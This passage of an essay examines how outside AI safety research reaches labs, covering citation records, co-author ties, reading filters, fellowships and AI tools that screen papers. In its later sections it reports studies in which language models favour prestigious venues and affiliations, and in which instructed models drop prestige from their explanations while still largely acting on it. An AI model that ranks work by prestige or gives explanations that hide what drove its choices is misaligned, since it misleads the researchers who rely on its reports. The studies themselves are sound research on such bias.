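Forums have the weakest record, with no entry in the table and no citation in either count. The best evidence in their favor is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous author, nostalgebraist, introduced in a LessWrong post in 2020. It converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they would produce if the model stopped computing there. Karvonen and colleagues, four of them at Anthropic, list it among the current techniques for interpreting models. They also compared their own approach with earlier methods that use a model's internals, and those based on the logit lens were the strongest on two of three secret-keeping tests. This use was in research rather than in a safeguard, but it shows that an idea can spread from a forum post without a known name, an institution or a conference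 behind it.

These counts probably understate the influence of forum posts, since an argument can spread without a citation. A researcher may also learn of a preprint on a forum but cite only the preprint, and the citation then counts toward arXiv rather than the forum.

Ties to the lab distinguish the cases better than venue does, because venue hardly varies. Anthropic staff were involved at some stage in every outside method that Anthropic demonstrably built into its safeguards, training or analysis of a model's internals, though for emergent misalignment they joined only for the remedy. Staff involvement is more mixed for the tests. But a co-author at the lab may also have supplied the idea, access to a model or the engineering that made the result usable, and without them the paper might have been worse or might not have existed. We can't use these cases to separate those contributions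 from the advantage of having someone inside who already knows the result.

### Why successes cannot give the odds

Suppose a complete record showed that labs had used 100 outside safety results, and that 80 of them had authors with ties to the lab. It would be tempting to conclude that ties made a result four times as likely to be used. The correct comparison also needs the results that labs did not use:

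Advantage of ties = (used results with ties ÷ used results without) ÷ (all results with ties ÷ all results without)

With 80 of the 100 successes coming from people with ties, the size of their advantage depends on their share of all outside safety research. If they produced 80% of it, the advantage would be (80 ÷ 20) ÷ (80 ÷ 20) = 1, which is no advantage. If they produced only 20%, it would be (80 ÷ 20) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 16.

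Even if labs were 16 times as likely to use a result from someone with ties, an author's actual chances would be unknown. Labs might use 16% of results from people with ties and 1% of the rest, or 1.6% and 0.1%. Someone choosing between a fellowship and another year of independent work would want to know which, and finding out requires counting the results that labs didn't use.

No one knows what share of outside safety work comes from people with ties to labs. In the conference data, which are only a very rough guide, about 16% of the 2026 safety papers with available text were connected to a safety organisation, programme or funder on the dataset's list. Many of those connections are not ties to a lab, and many real ties, such as friendships, don't show up in papers. Even if the share were known, combining it with six hand-picked successes would give a number that looks precise but has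 almost no evidence to support it.

The record of successes over-represents work by people with ties to the labs, because lab staff know the history of projects they worked on and have reason to mention it. Anthropic highlights the rapid-response method on a page that recruits new fellows, but it has no similar page for useful papers by strangers.

A fairer test would choose the papers before anyone knew what became of them. A researcher could take every outside safety preprint from one month, record each author's ties to each lab at that date, and search the labs' papers and system cards over the next two years. Later hires, such as Bowman's, would then not be counted as earlier connections. The search would still miss unpublished uses, but the sample would include papers that labs ignored. The researcher would also need to compare methods and benchmarks separately, because benchmarks get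 into system cards more easily, and that could be mistaken for an effect of their authors' contacts.

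## Consequences for researchers outside the networks

Lab researchers who read mostly work from familiar organisations save time but miss useful papers by everyone else. This year's conference papers give a rough idea of how many they miss.

### What a familiar-names filter misses

The creators of the conference dataset checked the full text of 954 safety papers from ICLR and ICML 2026. They linked 150 of them to a safety organisation, programme or funder on their list, and found no link for the other 804. Nobody knows how many papers in either group would be useful to a lab, so the rates below are assumptions. Suppose 10% of the linked papers are useful and 3% of the unlinked ones:

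- Linked: 10% × 150 = 15 useful papers
- Unlinked: 3% × 804 ≈ 24 useful papers

A researcher would open 10 linked papers to find a useful one, compared with 33 unlinked papers. At 15 minutes per paper, finding a useful one would take two and a half hours among the linked papers and more than eight among the unlinked ones, so it makes sense for anyone short of time to start with the linked papers. But a researcher who reads only those would miss 24 of the 39 useful papers, or 62%.

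Other assumptions change the result:

| Linked papers that are useful | Unlinked papers that are useful | Unlinked papers opened per find | Useful papers missed by reading only linked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 35% |
| 20% | 3% | 33 | 45% |
| 10% | 3% | 33 | 62% |
| 10% | 5% | 20 | 73% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 84% |

Unlinked papers outnumber linked ones by more than five to one, so they include most of the useful papers unless a linked paper is at least 5.4 times as likely to be useful as an unlinked one.

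The calculation also treats every useful paper as new to the reader, which makes the filter look more effective than it is. Lab staff advise many of the linked projects and hear about others from friends. If they already knew 10 of the 15 useful linked papers, the remaining 140 linked papers would include only five useful ones, or one in 28. For the best-connected readers, unlinked papers may be almost as good a use of time as linked ones.

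A link to a safety organisation is only a rough proxy for being known at a lab, but the example shows why a filter that makes sense for one reader can work badly for a lab. One person would need about 200 hours to skim the 804 papers, but 20 colleagues who divided them up would need about 10 hours each. If all 20 use the same filter instead, they will miss the same papers.

### Separation between neighbouring fields

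Work that could help a lab may come from a neighbouring field. AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias and lack of accountability, overlaps with AI safety in several places. For example, ethics researchers who write about transparency and safety researchers who write about interpretability are both trying to make opaque models easier to understand.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The two groups are similar in size, so the figure would have been around half if authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field.

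The method exaggerates the divide somewhat. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a safety paper together both count as more typical safety authors. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had both safety and ethics keywords. The 83.1% appears to come from comparing two groups, which hides this large mixed group.

Connections across the whole co-author network depend on a few prolific people, and the divide between safety and ethics research adds very little to that dependence. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they kept the same network and shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In their abstract, they say that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of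 the connections between the fields, but the corresponding result in the paper is about authors.

People can read each other's work without writing papers together, so *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the content of papers. It used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score how far each of about 3,500 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field. The study classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as constructive attempts to connect the two fields. The lack of engagement is less serious than these figures suggest, because a paper on a narrow technical method often has no reason to discuss the other field's positions.

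The two studies make it plausible that a lab safety team would miss relevant work by ethics researchers, even when both groups publish at the same conferences. Neither study measures how separated labs are from outsiders, because both fields include people from inside and outside the labs.

### The charge of insularity

Critics of the safety community say that a group that mainly reads its own work will reinvent existing methods. Academics who study language processing have made this complaint about newcomers to interpretability, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separated fields can rediscover each other's ideas without citing them. A lab may then spend months on a problem that someone else has already solved under another name.

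A close group can also share blind spots. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming AI with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers' hopes and their isolation from critics helped undermine their work, and the paper warns that safety researchers could over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour in the same way. It treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for stricter evidence for that reason.

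Several readers replied in the comments on Transformer's article. One called most of the criticism a few years out of date, because training programmes now advertise to people outside the community. Another pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants, partly to attract traditional academics, and could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. They also said that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference. The conference data support the general point, since most of the growth in safety papers comes from researchers with no link to the established organisations. But these replies are about who does safety research, and lab staff could keep reading the same few groups even if thousands of new people joined the field.

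A better defence is that familiarity saves time, because a researcher who knows an author's earlier work can skip some of the checking. The 10-to-33 comparison shows how much a filter could save if its assumptions are roughly right. The community's own standards may also suit labs better than those of academic reviewers. The reader who defended MATS said that fellows who don't publish at conferences are often doing work that academics find uninteresting, such as the kind the nonprofit Palisade does.

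Someone who runs a safety programme agreed with the critics, writing that the community has a start-up mindset and spends too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions. Another reader doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Nobody in the comments had data on this, but the divide between safety and ethics authors appears in conference papers, so academic publishing doesn't prevent researchers from forming separate groups.

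Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for keeping some distance between groups, because those that work independently can pursue different ideas, which a forced merger might dilute. This is a good reason for outsiders not to copy what labs already do, but a lab benefits from their independence only if someone there reads the results. Saving time therefore justifies an individual's reading habits much better than it justifies a whole lab sharing them.

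### What an outsider can do

No experiment has tested how an outsider can get lab staff to read a paper, so the evidence for every step here is indirect. The easiest steps are mostly about presenting and testing the work, and an author can take them without anyone's permission.

Deciding who should read the work helps a researcher choose where to publish it. One of Transformer's readers, a lawyer, suggested asking who would have to continue the work and writing for that person. If that is someone on Google DeepMind's safety team, a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum is a reasonable choice, because the team posts there. It is a worse choice for reaching OpenAI, where most researchers don't use LessWrong. A conference is more useful for reaching academics or building a record that strangers can check. The evidence for this advice is a few lab employees' accounts of their colleagues.

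Publishing both a preprint and a short post reaches more of these readers. The preprint is easy to cite and find in a literature search, while the post can explain in a few paragraphs why the result matters and give readers a place to raise objections. A free copy may also make AI tools more likely to cite the work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a 2026 audit of references written by language models, found that about 90% of the genuine references from two small GPT-5 models were open access, compared with 50 to 55% of the literature as a whole. Once the paper is written, the post is probably the step that takes the least extra work.

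The post should state one main result that a busy reader can repeat to a colleague, as with emergent misalignment. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested the effect of wording, but on AI reviewers. Six language models gave lower scores to papers rewritten in a less confident style than to the originals, though adding confident words to a hesitant version did not reliably raise its score. Authors still shouldn't hide uncertainty, but they can express it better by stating exactly which models the result holds for and how many runs support it than by scattering "may" and "possibly" through every paragraph.

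AI can help people who find it hard to write in English, but polished prose impresses readers less than it used to. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints. Papers with more complex language were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue than simpler ones when written without AI, but less likely when written with its help. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge effort from the writing will rely more on an author's pedigree and institution. An unknown author is therefore better off using AI to make a paper plainer than to make it sound more academic.

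Disclosing AI help seems fairly safe, at least with AI reviewers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) changed only the AI-use statement in 150 conference submissions and found no significant penalty for using AI to help with writing, code or research. But all six AI reviewers gave lower average scores when the statement said that AI had done all the work.

Testing a result on current models answers a lab researcher's reasonable objection that it may not hold for them, and it can be cheap. Leysen and colleagues, a team of four at the University of Antwerp, ran 23,652 reviews on six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, for about $1,380 at list prices. Batch discounts would have halved that. Studying a model's internal activity is harder because outsiders normally can't see inside the best closed models. They can use the strongest open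 model they can afford and say what they would expect to see in a larger one. If the work includes a test, it is worth releasing the test in a form that a lab can run in an afternoon, since the labs' documents suggest that tests spread without personal ties more easily than safeguards do.

### Emails, co-authors and fellowships

An outsider can also write to the lab researcher whose work is closest to the result. That researcher is a better choice than the most famous person at the company, who probably gets more email and may have less use for the finding. Three or four sentences can cover the result, the claim in the recipient's paper that it affects, and where to find the code.

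A sender's name and affiliation can affect whether researchers answer an email. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, describe an earlier field experiment in which people emailed researchers to ask for papers and data. The sender's apparent race affected replies to requests for paywalled papers, and affiliation mattered more for requests for datasets. The effects may differ in size when the sender is offering a result rather than asking for a favour, but a stranger from an unknown university can expect some emails to go unanswered for reasons unrelated to the work.

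AI assistants may increasingly sort those emails. AlDahoul and colleagues had five language models play a professor who could grant only one of two requests. Three large commercial models tended to favour people from poorer countries. Two small open models favoured people from the Global North, a group of mostly wealthy countries, even when both people's countries had the same income. When the models didn't have to choose, they granted every request. The forced choice is artificial, but it shows that the model a lab researcher uses could affect which strangers' emails reach them.

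When a co-author has ties to a lab, someone connected to the lab reads the work before it is published. The conference papers show that lab employees join projects that others lead, and the citation study of mathematicians suggests that such ties help. The simplest approach is to ask for something small, such as comments on an experiment plan, and let a collaboration develop from there.

A lab co-author can also bring a project under the company's publication rules. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and posts for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. People avoided some projects because they expected trouble getting approval. An outsider whose result might embarrass the company should therefore settle who can delay publication before inviting one of its employees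 as a co-author. A co-author at a nonprofit who used to work at the lab could offer some of the same contacts without this problem.

Fellowships offer the closest contact with lab staff, but most applicants don't get in. If MATS (about one offer for every 18 applicants), Pivotal (3%) and Anthropic (around 2%) decided independently, an average applicant to all three would have about a 10% chance of at least one offer:

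1 − (17/18 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 0.10

The true chance is probably lower for an average applicant, because the programmes look for similar people and the same strong candidates get several offers. Applying is worthwhile if the application itself is useful, for example because it requires a small research project. But roughly nine in ten people who applied to all three would still need another way to reach labs.

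### Researchers who cannot move or join

Many people can't take a full-time fellowship, for example because they care for a relative, need a visa or have a job they couldn't get back. A stipend helps people who are free to leave, but it doesn't solve these problems. People who move to the Bay Area or London also have to pay the high rents there before they have a job offer.

Researchers outside the networks can still publish, run tests and send emails, but only in the time their jobs leave. They also miss the casual conversations in which someone might tell them that a lab has already tried their idea. They therefore benefit more from asking one of their few informed contacts about a plan before starting than from asking that person to promote the finished paper.

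Contacts may be more valuable to distant researchers, as they seem to have been to distant semiconductor firms. One person at a lab who reliably forwards good papers could do more for a researcher in Nairobi or Warsaw than for one in Berkeley who already knows ten such people, though that first contact is hard to find.

People who stay outside the networks also keep some freedom. One of Transformer's readers advised researchers to have several sources of income so that no single funder shapes their judgement, but admitted that this takes time and energy. Someone with a secure university job can study a lab's weaknesses without worrying about a mentor's reference. That work may reach the lab more slowly, but journalists and regulators may give it more weight because its author has no stake in the company.

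### AI tools that find and screen papers

Reading every unlinked paper would take most people too long, but a language model could do it cheaply. Leysen and colleagues paid an average of 5.8 cents per review. At that price, a model could assess all 804 papers for about $47, and a month's output of more than 14,000 AI preprints for about $840.

The benefit depends on how well the AI distinguishes useful papers from the rest. Suppose it selects 80% of the 24 useful unlinked papers and wrongly selects 20% of the other 780. A researcher would then have about 175 papers to open, of which 19, or one in nine, would be useful. These selected papers would be slightly more rewarding to read than linked ones. If the AI instead selected half of the useful papers and 40% of the others, the researcher would open 27 papers for each useful one, which is hardly better than the 33 without the AI.

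Some evidence on AI reviewers supports the weaker case. Leysen and colleagues found that models often disagreed about which papers were better. Correlations between pairs of models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models on papers that human reviewers had clearly accepted, clearly rejected or found borderline. Reading the text alone, the models gave all three groups average scores between 7.0 and 7.2, while the human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. The models also found only 12% of the errors that Alharbi planted.

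Newer models probably do better. The Alignment journal's organisers describe a small, preliminary comparison in which the strongest models' ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other. They also report on a trial at the AAAI conference, where reviewers and authors rated AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors but found them weak on novelty and on significance, which is what a lab researcher wants to know before opening a paper.

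Relevance to a stated problem may be easier to judge than quality. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had a language model check whether search results met specific requirements, using only each result's title and a short extract. The model agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with each other. A lab researcher may therefore get more from asking an AI which papers test a monitor on long tasks than from asking which papers are good.

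### How a database can inherit a filter

An AI can only assess the papers someone gives it. The database of nearly 4,000 safety papers that Claude read began with about 350 from Claude's own searches and existing lists. The database's creator then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those 350, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about AI safety.

With this method, even a student whom nobody has cited can get into the database by citing three well-known safety papers. But the method reproduces the field's boundaries, because an ethics researcher or control engineer who solves a safety problem without citing the safety literature is left out, however useful the work is. The database also has few forum posts and at first missed some of the interpretability research that Anthropic publishes on the web. Its creator acknowledges the bias towards the starting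 papers and lets people submit missing ones. Outsiders can improve their chances of being included by citing the main safety papers on their topic, which is good practice anyway.

People who compiled a bibliography of safety research from 2016 to 2020 by hand filtered papers more strongly by organisation. They mostly asked safety organisations for their publications and checked the references in review articles. One commenter noticed that they had included a Dan Hendrycks paper with DeepMind co-authors but omitted one without them from the same year that had four times as many citations. The compilers replied that both were borderline for their topic and added the missing paper. They had tried to follow citations more widely, but found too few new papers per hour of work. Now that Claude can do the reading, the wider search is practical, so in this case AI has weakened the filter by organisation,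 though papers are still filtered by citation.

### Prestige bias in AI reviewers and recommenders

An AI may favour prestigious papers even when it is given every paper to compare. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a research question and ten papers, and asked for the best one. They then swapped the venues, citation counts, author records and affiliations between high- and low-prestige papers, but kept the titles and abstracts the same. The models changed 39.2% of their recommendations. The three commercial models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, changed between 22% and 27% of theirs.

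Some of these changes may be random, because the models ran at default settings and can give different answers to the same question. The direction of the change is more convincing: papers with the most prestigious details made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations, but the same papers received 32.5% after the swap. When Jinadu and colleagues instead gave elite details to one middling paper, the effect was small overall, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose that paper slightly less often than expected.

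Jinadu and colleagues found that venue influenced the recommendations most and affiliation hardly at all, although they estimated these weights with three small models. Their venue scale ranks arXiv preprints lowest. If lab staff rely on an AI that can see where each paper appeared, conference acceptance could affect the AI's recommendations more than it would affect the staff's own choices.

Affiliation matters more in some tests of AI reviewers. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) showed nine models the same 252 papers with authors from stronger or weaker universities. Most ratings were the same, but when they differed, every model favoured the stronger university more often. GPT-4o Mini, for example, favoured the stronger university in about 15% of comparisons and the weaker one in 6 or 7%. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) also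 found that GPT-4o Mini gave lower quality scores to papers from less prestigious universities, although the effect on rejections was smaller and mostly not robust. In both studies the models saw an affiliation but no venue or citation count, so they had fewer other signs of prestige to use.

Alharbi found no effect of affiliation. One model's average score was 7.43 with the authors hidden, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because models that barely distinguish accepted from rejected papers may not respond much to anything. The studies used different models, prompts and institutions, so the safest conclusion is that the bias is common but not universal, and that anyone who builds a screening tool should test their chosen model for it.

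AI search tools can also favour particular websites. In Song and colleagues' study, all 12 models preferred the most common site for scholarly papers over an average site, by 16 to 34 percentage points, when the results met the same requirements. Across shopping, hotel and scholarly searches, models typically chose a worse result from a preferred site over a better one from a disfavoured site 68% of the time. When the worse result came from the disfavoured site, they chose it only 2% of the time. A paper that exists only on its author's personal page could be passed over for this reason, which is another reason to post it on a standard site.

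Evidence from actual readers is more encouraging. Kusumegi and colleagues studied visits to arXiv after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Compared with people who came from Google, Bing users began to open newer papers with fewer citations. But when language models write references, they mostly cite famous work. In the 2026 audit, the typical genuine reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. One possible explanation is that a model without search tends to reproduce what appeared most often in its training data, while a search can find papers that weren't in that data. Lab researchers looking for unfamiliar work are therefore better off having an AI search for papers rather than relying only on its training.

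Telling a model to ignore prestige only partly works. In Jinadu and colleagues' experiment, a strong instruction to judge only the content cut the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. Mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so a researcher who checked only the explanations would think the problem had nearly gone. A milder instruction seemed to make the three commercial models slightly worse.

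Removing names, venues and web addresses before the AI sees a paper should work better. Song and colleagues found that hiding the source weakened the models' preferences. Some preference may remain, because *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) found that models could often narrow down a paper's author from the title and abstract. The models chose from only five candidates, though, which is far easier than identifying an author from the whole field.

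A lab could test such a tool on papers it already knows to be useful. It would remove the identifying details, mix the papers with several hundred others and count how many of the useful ones the AI selects. The test set should include papers that reached the lab without a personal contact, since a tool that finds only the work of personal contacts would still miss researchers outside the networks.
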